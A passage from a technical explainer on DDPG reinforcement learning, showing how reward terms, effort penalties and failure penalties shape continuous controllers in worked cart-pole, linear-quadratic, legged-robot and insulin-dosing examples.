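# Reward Design and Safety Penalties in Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) Control

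## What is DDPG, and how does a reward become a controller?

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for control problems with continuous actions, such as setting a force, a steering angle or a heating power. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The algorithm trains two neural networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor maps the state of a system to a single action, and after training it is the controller. The critic estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state.

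Instead of writing the controller's rules by hand, the engineer writes a reward, a formula that scores every moment of operation. Training then adjusts the actor until its behaviour scores well. Where failure is serious, the formula often subtracts a large number for failure and a small one for effort. These penalties reflect the engineer's priorities, but they affect the controller indirectly, through the critic, and how well they work depends largely on the critic.

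### A pole on a cart

A pole hinged to a cart illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A motor pushes the cart left or right along a track, but nothing drives the hinge, so the pole can be moved only by moving the cart. At each short time step, the controller reads the *state* (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and applies an *action*, here a force. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the state. DDPG's policy, usually written μ(s), is deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same force. Such a policy needs no memory if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines this condition as the Markov property.

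Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the default in MathWorks' *rlDDPGAgentOptions*, and steps of 0.02 seconds, a reward one second away counts for 61% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

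A cart-pole ready to run ships with the engineering software MATLAB. MathWorks' *Compare Agents on Continuous Cart Pole Swing-Up* gives the set-up. The pole starts out hanging straight down, and the controller has to swing it up and then keep it there "using minimal control effort". The force can take any value from −15 to 15 newtons. An episode, meaning one attempt, lasts up to 25 seconds or 1,250 steps, but ends at once if the cart moves more than 3.5 metres from its start. The reward at each step is

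r = −0.1(5θ² + x² + 0.05u²) − 100B

where θ is the pole's angle from upright in radians, x is the cart's distance from the centre in metres, and u is the force at the previous step in newtons. B is 1 when the cart is out of bounds and 0 otherwise.

Multiplied out, the formula has three terms. The task term, −0.5θ² − 0.1x², lowers the reward when the pole is not upright or the cart is not centred. The effort term, −0.005u², lowers it when the motor applies force, and the penalty, −100B, lowers it when the cart leaves the track. MathWorks' *Use Predefined Control System Environments* groups the task and effort terms as a "quadratic regulator" reward, a form familiar from classical control, and lists the penalty separately as a "cart limit penalty". No term is ever positive, so the best possible reward for a step is zero, with the pole upright, the cart in the middle and the motor idle. A pole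 hanging straight down subtracts about 4.9 points per step. The penalty applies only to the cart, so a fall of the pole lowers the task term but does not end the episode.

The worked examples describe the track as frictionless, but MathWorks also lists a default cart damping of 10 newtons per metre per second, which matters for reproducing the numbers. If that default applies, a steady 15 N push can sustain a cart speed of no more than about 1.5 metres per second, so the cart is more sluggish than "frictionless" suggests.

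### How the critic learns

DDPG trains the actor to output an action directly, so the controller doesn't have to search for the action with the highest Q. When there are only a few actions, such as the positions of a joystick, a controller can compute Q for each one and take the best. When the action is a continuous force, finding the best one means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dividing the range into discrete settings helps only in small systems. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, which has 2,187 possible actions even with just three settings per joint.

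Both networks start with random weights. At every step, the program feeds the state to the actor, adds random noise to the output and applies the sum to the cart. Without the noise, a deterministic actor would provide almost no data on the effect of a slightly harder or softer push. Lillicrap and colleagues used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value stays close to the one before, because objects with inertia respond poorly to pushes that change direction at every step. MathWorks' *Train Default DDPG Agent to Swing Up and Balance Continuous Cart-Pole* uses the same kind. With its settings, each noise value is nine tenths of the previous one plus a random value with a standard deviation of 1 N, which gives a typical disturbance of about 2.3 N.

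The program stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s'), where s' is the next state, in a *replay buffer*. In the original experiments, the buffer held a million records, and each update drew 64 of them at random. Successive steps of a moving cart are nearly identical, so random draws give each update a more varied set of records. Records from earlier versions of the actor stay useful because the critic's target depends on what the actor would do next, not on how the stored action was chosen. Learning from such records is called off-policy learning.

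For each record in the sample, the program computes a target for the critic:

y = r + γQ'(s', μ'(s'))

This is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of everything after it, on the assumption that the actor picks the next action. Suppose the pole leans by 0.2 radians, the cart is 0.5 metres off centre and the last force was 4 N. The reward is then −0.1(0.2 + 0.25 + 0.8) = −0.125. If the estimate for the next state is −10, the target is −0.125 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.025. A critic that currently outputs −12 for this record has a squared error of about 3.9, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average of such errors over the sample:

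L = (1/N) Σ (y − Q(s, a))²

Most of the target in this example is itself an estimate. If the same network supplied both the estimate and the target, every correction would also shift the target. DDPG reduces this problem by computing the target with *target networks*, written Q' and μ' in the formula, which are separate copies of the critic and actor that follow the originals slowly. After each update, a copy's weights become τ times the original network's weights plus (1 − τ) times its own. Lillicrap and colleagues set τ to 0.001, so a copy needs roughly 700 updates to close half the gap to a fixed set of weights. When they removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their tasks.

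A record that ends an episode has no next state to estimate, so MathWorks' *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) Agent* sets its target to the reward alone, y = r. The −100 penalty enters the critic's training through this target. At first, only the step that took the cart off the track has a target near −100. The penalty then affects the targets of progressively earlier steps as the critic's estimates, and then the slow copies, come to reflect it.

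### How the actor learns

The actor's update uses the critic's current estimates:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), with a = μ(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, which is how much the estimated return would rise if the force were one newton greater. The second is how the force would change with each of the actor's weights. Their product gives the direction in which to move the weights. For example, the actor might output 4 N in a state where the critic estimates a return of −10.0 at 4 N and −9.8 at 5 N. The update then raises the force in that state and, because the network generalises, in similar ones. If the estimate at 5 N were −10.3, the update would lower the force.

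The reward does not appear in this formula and affects the actor only through the slope of the critic. Adding 50 to every Q value would therefore leave the actor's update unchanged. A penalty matters to the extent that it changes how Q varies with force, at the states in the buffer and at the force the actor currently selects. Suppose a cart is moving so fast near the edge of the track that no available force can stop it. Every force leads off the track, so the critic's estimate is very low but almost flat, and the penalty gives the actor hardly any guidance. Half a second earlier, when braking could still have worked, the same penalty may produce a steep slope.

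The critic is trained to estimate values accurately, but the actor uses the slope of those estimates, which can be wrong even when the values are nearly right. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) warned in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the slope of an approximate critic need not point towards higher value. They proved that the actor's update is exact for a restricted class of critics, fitted to minimise the error in the slope itself. DDPG's critic is a general neural network fitted to values, so that guarantee does not apply.

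The procedure still works on the cart-pole. MathWorks reports that its DDPG agent reached the stopping score after 450 episodes and then, with the noise off, swung the pole up and balanced it for a total reward of about −380. A pole hanging motionless loses that much reward in a second and a half, so almost all of the loss probably comes from the swing-up.

### Where the method came from

Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's weights in the direction of higher return, mostly used random policies before DDPG. In 2014, Silver and colleagues proved that deterministic policies also have such a gradient and that it can be computed without a model of the system. Researchers had believed that the gradient did not exist or that computing it required a model. The theorem gives the actor update above, with the true Q in place of an estimate. Silver and colleagues also showed that the deterministic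 gradient is the limit of the ordinary policy gradient as the randomness shrinks to zero. A random policy's gradient averages over states and actions, while the deterministic one averages over states only, so estimating it takes fewer samples when there are many joints or motors to control.

Lillicrap and colleagues extended the deterministic method to large neural networks a year later. They stabilised training with a replay buffer and a target network, both taken from the Deep Q Network, a program that had learned to play Atari games. The resulting algorithm, DDPG, handled more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the physics scores 1, DDPG averaged 0.84 on the cart-pole swing-up, against 0.24 for the earlier method with a replay buffer but no target networks. The critic's estimates were close to the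 true returns on simple tasks such as this one and less accurate on harder ones. These first DDPG experiments already mixed task, effort and penalty terms in their rewards. All the simulated physics tasks included a small penalty for action, and the walking tasks also gave a negative reward for a fall and ended the episode early.

### TD3 and current use

DDPG's best-known successor is TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that DDPG's critic tends to overestimate. The actor learns to choose actions with high Q values, including some that are high only by mistake, and these errors carry over into the next targets. TD3 makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target, because the policy learns to avoid underestimated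 actions but favours overestimated ones. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates. It also adds a little noise to the next action in the target, so that narrow spikes in the critic's estimates have less effect. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this smoothing also favours actions that hold up under disturbance, which may help where failures are possible.

In their tests, with ten runs per task, TD3 scored 4,372 on a simulated four-legged robot, while a standard DDPG implementation scored 1,005. On a two-legged running task, TD3 scored 9,637 and the standard DDPG scored 3,306, but DDPG reached 8,577 when it used TD3's network design and settings without any of the three changes. Both methods got the maximum score on balancing a single pole.

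The newer TD3 does not always outperform DDPG, either. When MathWorks trained several algorithms on its cart-pole, DDPG scored −378 and soft actor-critic (SAC), a related algorithm with a deliberately random policy, scored −391. TD3 failed to swing the pole up and scored −6,410, close to what a pole left hanging for the full 25 seconds would score. MathWorks trained each algorithm only once, with one random seed, and cautions against ranking the methods by these results. They do show how much performance can depend on settings and luck, even on a small problem.

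DDPG is still used for teaching and engineering in 2026, and MATLAB R2026b includes it, but research has largely moved to its descendants. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls DDPG the canonical method of its class but builds on TD3. *HypEMBER* (2026), a method for controlling families of dynamical systems, also builds on TD3, noting that errors in DDPG's critic may pass into the policy. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data rather than a replay buffer of old experience, as the de facto standard for training robots in simulation. Their own versions of TD3 and SAC taught simulated humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, faster than PPO. They also averaged the two critics because this worked better for them than taking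 the lower value, a signature feature of TD3.

In *FastTD3*, an earlier paper from much the same team, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid with a reward that other engineers had tuned for PPO. The reward produced a natural walk under PPO, but under their TD3 variant it produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalty terms fixed the problem, but when the team used the strengthened reward with PPO, the robot walked too slowly. The effect of a reward's weights seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

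## How does the price of effort change the way a controller balances?

The effort term sets how heavily the reward penalises force relative to error. In the cart-pole reward from MathWorks, the motor's full 15 N incurs a penalty of 0.005 × 15² = 1.125 points per step. A tilt incurs the same penalty only at 1.5 radians (86 degrees), and an off-centre cart only at 3.35 metres, just short of where the episode ends. A second of full force loses 56 points, while a second with the pole hanging down loses 247, so pushing hard to get the pole up increases the total reward.

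A larger penalty on effort makes the best controller gentler and slower to correct errors. Under some conditions, the best policy is to stop trying to balance. The cart-pole's equations are too complicated to show this by hand, but a simpler unstable system can be solved exactly.

### The best controller for a simple unstable system

Suppose that x measures how far a system is from its target, and that this error grows by 10% per step when nothing pushes back. A controller adds a push u:

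x' = 1.1x + u

Each step costs x² + ρu², where ρ is the price of effort, and the reward is the negative of this cost. This is a linear-quadratic problem. Its best controller is u = −Kx, which pushes against the error x in proportion to its size, and K is called the gain. Each step multiplies the error by 1.1 − K. The best K is never above 1.1, so the error shrinks if K is above 0.1 and grows if K is below 0.1.

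To find the best K, assume that the total discounted cost from x onwards is Px² for some number P. Pushing with u now and acting optimally afterwards then costs

x² + ρu² + γP(1.1x + u)²

This is the quantity that DDPG's critic estimates, with the sign reversed. A harder push raises the effort charge and lowers the cost of the remaining error. The best push is the one at which these two slopes cancel, 2ρu + 2γP(1.1x + u) = 0, which gives

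K = 1.1γP / (ρ + γP)

Substituting this push into the cost gives an equation for P:

P = 1 + 1.21γρP / (ρ + γP)

With no discounting (γ = 1) and ρ = 1, the equation becomes P² − 1.21P − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is P = 1.77, so K = 1.1 × 1.77 / 2.77 = 0.70. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Price ρ | Discount factor γ | Gain K | Error multiplier per step | Error after ten steps, starting at 1 |
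|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

When the penalty on effort is close to zero, the best controller removes almost all of the error in one step. With a penalty of 100, it takes about five steps to halve the error.

The slower recovery lets disturbances push the system closer to unsafe states. Suppose that random gusts with a standard deviation of 1 disturb x at every step. The best gains stay the same, but x now varies around the target with a standard deviation of 1.09 when ρ = 1 and 2.06 when ρ = 100. If the unsafe states began at a distance of 4 from the target and the gusts followed a normal distribution, the first controller would be in them on about 0.02% of steps and the second on about 5%. A larger penalty on effort therefore shrinks the safety margin,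 the distance a controller keeps from unsafe states, even when the safety terms in the reward stay the same.

### When giving up is optimal

In the last row of the table, the error grows by 2% per step under the best possible controller. Nothing has gone wrong in the calculation. Starting from an error of 1, these are the total discounted costs of four policies when γ = 0.8 and ρ = 100:

- Doing nothing (K = 0) costs 31.
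- Bringing the error down with the undiscounted optimum (K = 0.23) costs 15.7.
- Holding the error exactly where it is (K = 0.1) costs 10.0.
- Letting it drift slowly away (K = 0.08) costs 9.8.

Drifting incurs a slightly smaller total penalty than holding because it saves effort now, when penalties count in full, and adds error later, when they are discounted. After ten steps, the error has grown by 22%, but a penalty at that point counts only 11% as much as one now.

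The best controller lets the error grow only when the effort penalty ρ is large and the horizon is short. Without discounting, an error that grows forever adds up to an infinite penalty, so preventing it is worth any finite effort. However large ρ is, K never falls below 0.19 and the error shrinks by at least 9% per step. In this example, the controller also shrinks the error when the horizon is short but ρ is small. With γ = 0.8 and ρ = 1, K is 0.63 and the error halves in about one step. At the same γ, the best controller lets the error grow once ρ passes about 67.

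If a system's error grows by a factor a per step, no effort penalty makes drifting optimal as long as the discount factor γ is above 1/a. This threshold is 0.91 for 10% growth per step and 0.99, the usual discount factor in DDPG, for 1% growth. Slower instabilities are easier to neglect because their consequences arrive later. At a γ of 0.97, which Seo and colleagues found helpful for simple humanoid walking tasks, a large enough penalty could make drifting optimal for growth of up to about 3% per step. Shortening the time step without raising γ makes the problem worse because it shortens the horizon in seconds.

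The horizon also matters on the cart-pole. Over a full episode, leaving the motor idle and the pole hanging loses about 6,170 points, while the controller that MathWorks trained loses about 380. Even if the effort penalty made up all of the 380, its weight could rise 16-fold before idling scored better. However, training maximises the discounted return, and with γ = 0.99, hanging for ever loses only about 490. Swinging up is therefore certain to remain worthwhile only up to a 1.3-fold increase. The true limit is higher, because effort makes up only part of the 380 and discounting shrinks that part too, but it is much lower than the undiscounted totals suggest.

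### Full force, no force or a smooth push

The formula for the charge matters as well as its price. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, worked out the best control for three kinds of charge, assuming continuous time and a force that acts linearly on the system. At any moment, one more unit of push is worth some amount m in better future states. In DDPG's terms, m is the slope of the critic before the effort charge. The best action a, between −1 and 1, maximises m × a minus the charge:

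| Value of a unit of push, m | No charge | Charge equal to the size of a | Charge equal to a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no penalty on effort, any useful push is best made at full force, so the controller switches from one extreme to the other when m, the value of each unit of push, changes sign. Engineers call this bang-bang control. An absolute-value penalty is the same for every unit of push, so the controller does nothing while a unit's value is below its penalty and uses full force once it is above. With a squared penalty, each extra unit adds a larger penalty than the last, so the best action is m/2 until it reaches the limit, and the force changes smoothly.

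The linear example needs no extreme force even with ρ = 0, because its steps are long. Its best gain is then 1.1, which removes the error exactly in a single step. As the steps get shorter, removing the error in one step takes more and more force. The example's motor has no limit, but a limited motor would eventually reach its maximum.

To test whether trained controllers behave like this, Seyde and colleagues took four algorithms and restricted each policy to the two extreme outputs for every motor. The algorithms were PPO, SAC, MPO (another method that learns from stored data) and DreamerV2 (which learns a model from images), but not DDPG. On simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with four runs per setting, the restricted controllers generally scored about as well as the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted MPO controllers also used mostly extreme actions on tasks without an effort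 penalty, such as walking and spinning an object with a finger. On the cart-pole swing-up, which has an effort penalty, they used full force to raise the pole and almost none to balance it. The restricted controllers balanced the pole too, but they used full force at every step and were penalized for it. An actor that always uses full force may therefore have correctly learned to maximize its reward, although saturated actions can also be a training fault.

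It is less clear that an effort penalty makes a controller more robust. Seyde and colleagues added penalties for large actions and changes in action to two walking tasks, then tested the controllers with delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings. The penalties made the actions smaller and smoother, but robustness improved only slightly, and performance on the four-legged task fell. Full-force controllers coped with the disturbances about as well as continuous ones, perhaps because a simulated robot's inertia smooths out the switching. A real robot's gearboxes wear and its motors heat up, so the case for an effort penalty is probably stronger on hardware than these tests suggest.

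Effort penalties can also stop a controller from discovering how to do a task. Seyde and colleagues made three tasks sparse, meaning the controller earned nothing until it was already doing fairly well, and subtracted up to 0.5 points per step for effort. The continuous controllers reduced their effort and ended with returns of zero, while the full-force controllers solved the same tasks. The full-force controllers could not reduce their effort, so the penalty gave them no reason to stop exploring.

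### Jerky control that nobody asked for

Controllers can also be jerky when the best policy is smooth. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a one-dimensional task in which the controller sees its distance from a target and its action moves it by exactly the chosen amount, so the best action equals the distance. TD3 learned something close to a switch between two extremes, which made it oscillate around the target, and the other algorithms they tried behaved similarly. Mysore and colleagues suspect that oscillation learned early in training is a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a better one exists.

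Their remedy, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), leaves the reward alone and adds two penalties to the actor's own objective. One penalises the difference between the actions for successive states, and the other the difference between the actions for a state and for a slightly perturbed copy of it. These penalties reach the actor directly, so errors in the critic cannot distort them as they can a charge in the reward. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 DDPG agents with and without CAPS on each of four tasks, and measured jerkiness by how much high-frequency content the actions contained:

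| Task | Reward, DDPG | Reward, with CAPS | Jerkiness, DDPG | Jerkiness, with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −146 | −188 | 47.6 | 7.1 |
| Lunar lander | 217 | 182 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| Reaching arm | −4.3 | −5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 225 | 253 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

On the pendulum, jerkiness fell by 85%. The reward also clearly dropped, which Mysore and colleagues attribute to a slower approach to the goal. On the other tasks, the reward differences were small compared with the spread between agents. DDPG barely learned the four-legged task, where the other algorithms scored more than 3,000, so its smoothness there means little. The benefit was larger on a real quadrotor drone. Earlier controllers, trained with an elaborate reward, oscillated enough to overheat the motors, and only a few were fit to fly. With CAPS and a simpler reward, the drone used almost 80% less power.

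Newer work suggests that the timing of a smoothness penalty matters. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept only the penalty on changes between successive actions and raised its weight linearly from zero to its final value during training. They tested the method with PPO and SAC on five tasks, with ten training runs each. Jerkiness fell by 63% on average, and the mean return was at least as high as without the penalty in all ten combinations of algorithm and task. The return held up partly because they had picked the smoothest setting that kept it close to the original.

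Ahn and colleagues also compared a gradually increasing penalty with a constant one on a four-legged robot trained with SAC. The return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with the gradual increase, which still reduced jerkiness by about three quarters. The constant penalty made the actions even smoother, but the robot performed much worse. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a policy can more easily learn what earns reward first and smooth its actions afterwards than search for reward while a strong penalty restricts it. They also note earlier reports that penalizing changes of action in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

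DDPG's replay buffer stores each reward as a single number. If an engineer raises the effort weight in the reward halfway through training, the stored rewards still reflect the old weight, and the critic learns from a mixture of old and new rewards. Storing each reward term separately avoids this, and so does putting the penalty in the actor's objective instead of the reward, because the program recalculates it at every update.

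A reward can also favour calm movement without penalising effort. Yang, Komura and Li (2018), in *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used DDPG to keep a simulated humanoid standing after a push. The reward had six terms: two for an upright torso and pelvis, two for the position of the centre of mass and two for its velocity. The velocity terms reward stillness regardless of the force required. The humanoid learned to tilt its feet and push off with its ankles, much as people do.

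### Robots that stand still

Penalizing effort can teach a robot not to move. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a small four-legged robot trained with PPO. The robot earned reward for matching a commanded velocity and lost reward for power use, slipping feet and jerky joint motion, among other things. It could learn to ignore the command and stand still, since standing still keeps several of the penalties low.

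The formula for the velocity reward also encourages standing still. The reward is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the difference between the commanded and actual velocities. A robot that stands still receives 78% of the maximum when told to walk at 0.5 metres per second, but only 11% when told to walk at 1.5 metres per second. Training began with slow commands, when standing still lost the least reward. Aractingi and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from zero to one, so that the robot learned to walk before it learned to walk efficiently. In three runs of each version, training without this gradual increase was slower and less consistent, and it ended with a lower reward.

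Aractingi and colleagues also varied only the weight of the power penalty, in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second. With no penalty, the robot used 17.7 watts and missed the target speed by 0.08 metres per second. A weight of 4 cut the power to 10.2 watts and raised the error to 0.15 metres per second. At a weight of 20, the robot used 5.5 watts and missed by 0.28 metres per second. They report that training no longer produced good gaits above a weight of 10. Over the lower part of this range, a designer can save a lot of power by giving up a little accuracy.

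A survival bonus can discourage movement, just as too large an effort penalty can. Many walking tasks give a fixed reward for every time step the robot stays upright. A fall ends the episode and forfeits all later bonuses, so the bonus acts as a penalty for falling. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 5, standing still forever has a return of 500. Suppose a clumsy early gait earns one extra point per time step but has a 1% chance of a fall at each one. Its expected return is 6 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 302, so standing still is much better. With a bonus of 1, the returns are almost equal, at 100 for standing still and 100.5 for the gait.

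Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, training TD3 ten times with each and leaving the bonus out of the final scores. A bonus of 1 scored highest by a wide margin. Without a bonus, the walker tended to fall forwards, which earns some reward for speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. The walker also often got stuck standing still when the actor chose target angles for the joints instead of torques, because holding one set of angles is enough to stand. Starting the early training episodes from more varied postures helped with this.

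A designer can check in advance whether moving will score higher than standing still. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed, a penalty of 20 times the error in speed and a penalty of 0.04 times the motors' power. A robot that stands still scores zero because the speed penalty cancels the bonus. A robot moving at the target speed loses only the energy penalty. In simulation, the trained robot used 31 units of energy per metre at its slowest speed and 91 at its fastest. If these units are joules, the energy penalty took between 6% and 18% of the bonus, and its weight would have had to rise at least fivefold before standing still scored higher than any of these gaits.

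This moderate energy penalty changed how the robot moved without stopping it. With the same weights at three target speeds, the robot learned to walk, trot and bound, although nobody had programmed these gaits. At the slowest speed, it used 65% less energy per metre than with a conventional controller that planned movements from a model but did not directly minimise energy.

Discounting can make a robot postpone effort instead of avoiding it. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its main reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target, and penalties for movement throughout. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps later counts for 13% of the same penalty now, so waiting can lower the total discounted penalty even if the late sprint uses more energy. The paper countered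 this with another small penalty for waiting while far from the target.

Some rewards work without careful tuning of the energy penalty. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes training Minitaur, a four-legged robot, with a reward for distance covered minus a penalty for energy use. Learning worked over a wide range of energy weights, so the team did not tune the one they used. The exact weight may have mattered little because the reward has no survival bonus. A robot that stands still earns nothing, so any gait whose distance reward exceeds its energy penalty scores better.

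### Does the right price depend on the algorithm?

In the humanoid experiments in *FastTD3*, TD3 needed stronger penalties than PPO, which suggests that the right penalty depends on the learning algorithm. Seo and colleagues suspect that standard rewards suit PPO because engineers have tuned them for it. Pendulum measurements by Mysore and colleagues fit this account. Without a smoothness penalty, DDPG and TD3 were about five times as jerky as PPO and SAC. Mysore and colleagues suggest that stochastic policies, such as those of PPO and SAC, learn smoother control because they explore more widely. SAC is the fairer comparison because it scored about as well as DDPG on the task, while PPO did much worse.

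The evidence from *FastTD3* is thin. Seo and colleagues looked at four gaits, one for each combination of algorithm and reward, and judged them by appearance. They concluded that an algorithm's return may not show whether its gait is usable on a robot.

Seven months later, Seo and colleagues, much the same team, found that a single reward could serve both kinds of algorithm. They used fewer than ten reward terms for humanoid walking, where 20 or more are common. They kept a penalty on changes in action and raised all the penalties gradually as the robot learned to stay upright for longer. Nearly the same terms produced robust walking with TD3, SAC and PPO, and on two robots. The team had also changed the design of its networks and cut the maximum exploration noise for TD3 from 0.4 to 0.05, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reward. At least some of the earlier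 mismatch may have come from the training settings, or from applying the full penalties too early.

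## How large must the penalty for failure be?

The cart-pole reward from MathWorks subtracts 100 points when the cart leaves the track. A controller loses that much in less than half a second if the pole is left hanging. Leaving the track also ends the episode and prevents further losses, so the controller can score higher by leaving than by staying. The penalty has to cancel this gain. It also has to outweigh any reward that the controller can collect between the action that makes failure inevitable and the failure itself, which may come much later.

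### When failing costs less than carrying on

The agent loses 4.93 points per step when the pole hangs in the middle of the track with the motor idle. If the pole hangs there forever, the discounted loss is 493 points at the default discount factor of 0.99, which the MathWorks cart-pole example leaves unchanged.

Now suppose the cart leaves the track after N steps and incurs a penalty P. Counting only the pole's angle, the discounted loss is

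493(1 − γᴺ) + γᴺP

Leaving the track scores γᴺ(493 − P) more than hanging for ever, where N is the number of steps the cart takes to leave and P is the penalty. This difference is positive for any penalty below 493, however long the cart takes. With the default damping, a cart under full force needs at least 117 steps to travel 3.5 metres. At that minimum, with a penalty of 100, leaving scores 121 points more.

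The other reward terms reduce this advantage. Pushing at full force for 117 steps loses about 78 points, and being off-centre loses about 20 more. That leaves an advantage of about 20 points, or less, since the cart needs time to pick up speed. Without damping, the cart would leave the track sooner and the advantage would be larger.

Swinging the pole up scores better than driving off the track or staying on it without a swing-up. The controller that MathWorks trained lost a total of 380 points when it swung the pole up, and discounting can only reduce that figure, while driving off the track has a discounted loss of about 470. But a controller that has not yet discovered the swing-up can improve its score by driving off the track, and it may then never learn to swing the pole up.

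This seems to have happened to two of the other algorithms that MathWorks trained on the same cart-pole. A basic policy gradient agent scored −862 and a basic actor-critic agent scored −958, and neither swung the pole up. Both scores are far better than the roughly −6,170 an agent would get if the pole hung down for a full episode. A cart pushed off the track at full force throughout would score about −860, so both agents probably ended their episodes within three or four seconds.

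With the same reward, DDPG still learned to swing the pole up in both of MathWorks' examples. An incentive to fail can leave training stuck on a policy that fails, but whether this happens depends on the algorithm, the exploration noise and chance.

The penalty of 100 looks weakest near the ends of the track. If the cart is ten steps from the edge and the pole is hanging, driving off loses at most about 160 discounted points, including the penalty. Swinging the pole up from there would probably lose more than 200. So even a perfectly trained controller might leave the track from some states, though never from the middle.

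### Ending an episode as an escape

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran into the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, where they used SAC to train a simulated artificial pancreas to choose an insulin dose every five minutes. Their reward was the negative of a risk score, which rises as blood glucose moves away from healthy levels. An episode ended if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 milligrams per decilitre. Since the reward was always negative, the controller could get the best return by reaching one of these extremes as quickly as possible.

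Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode this way. The risk score is 25 at glucose levels of 70 and 280, and a patient who stayed at one of those levels forever would accumulate a discounted loss of 2,500. The penalty was 40 times that, so it would exceed the accumulated loss even for patients with much higher risk scores.

When they adapted a trained controller to a new patient, they removed the penalty and added 100 to every reward instead. The two methods are closer than they look. A bonus b on every step until failure at step N has a discounted value of

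b(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ) = b / (1 − γ) − γᴺ · b / (1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second equals the amount that a penalty of b / (1 − γ) at step N would subtract from the return. If only failure ends an episode and γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every reward therefore has the same effect on the best policy as a penalty of 10,000. On the cart-pole, adding 4.93 points to every step would have the same effect as raising the penalty by 493. Fox and colleagues report that returns were more consistent during training without the penalty of 100,000, an early sign that very large penalties cause numerical problems.

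*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots how the score of a simulated inverted pendulum varies with the controller's parameters. When the reward consists of costs and a fall ends the episode, a false optimum appears, which is a setting that scores better than all its neighbours but worse than another setting elsewhere. If an optimiser settles there, the controller makes the pendulum fall, which avoids further costs. The paper argues that earlier work had not stressed this danger enough.

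Positive rewards instead give the agent a reason to avoid ending an episode early. In *DeepMimic* (2018), simulated characters learned to imitate recorded human movements. An episode ended when the torso or head touched the ground, and the character received zero reward for the remaining time steps. Losing the reward it could have earned by continuing to move well discouraged the character from falling, without any explicit penalty. Ending the episode also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

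When a reward contains both positive terms and penalties, scaling it down after a safety violation can weaken both. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) examines a method that treats each violation as a partial termination and removes a fraction δ of the reward, with a larger δ for more serious violations. At δ = 0.5, a robot that breaks a limit loses half its task reward but also escapes half its penalty for power use, and at δ = 1 it can use any amount of power without penalty. The paper solves this by making every term non-negative, so that the robot receives a bounded reward for using little power instead of a penalty for using a lot.

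### A penalty large enough for any unsafe action

Comparing failure with hanging gives a penalty size for only one state and one alternative. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a penalty that is large enough in every state. They illustrate the problem with a car approaching a pedestrian. Once the car is too fast and too close to stop, a collision is unavoidable. An action that puts the car in this position is unsafe, but the penalty arrives only at the collision, so it must be large enough to lower the value of an action taken several steps earlier.

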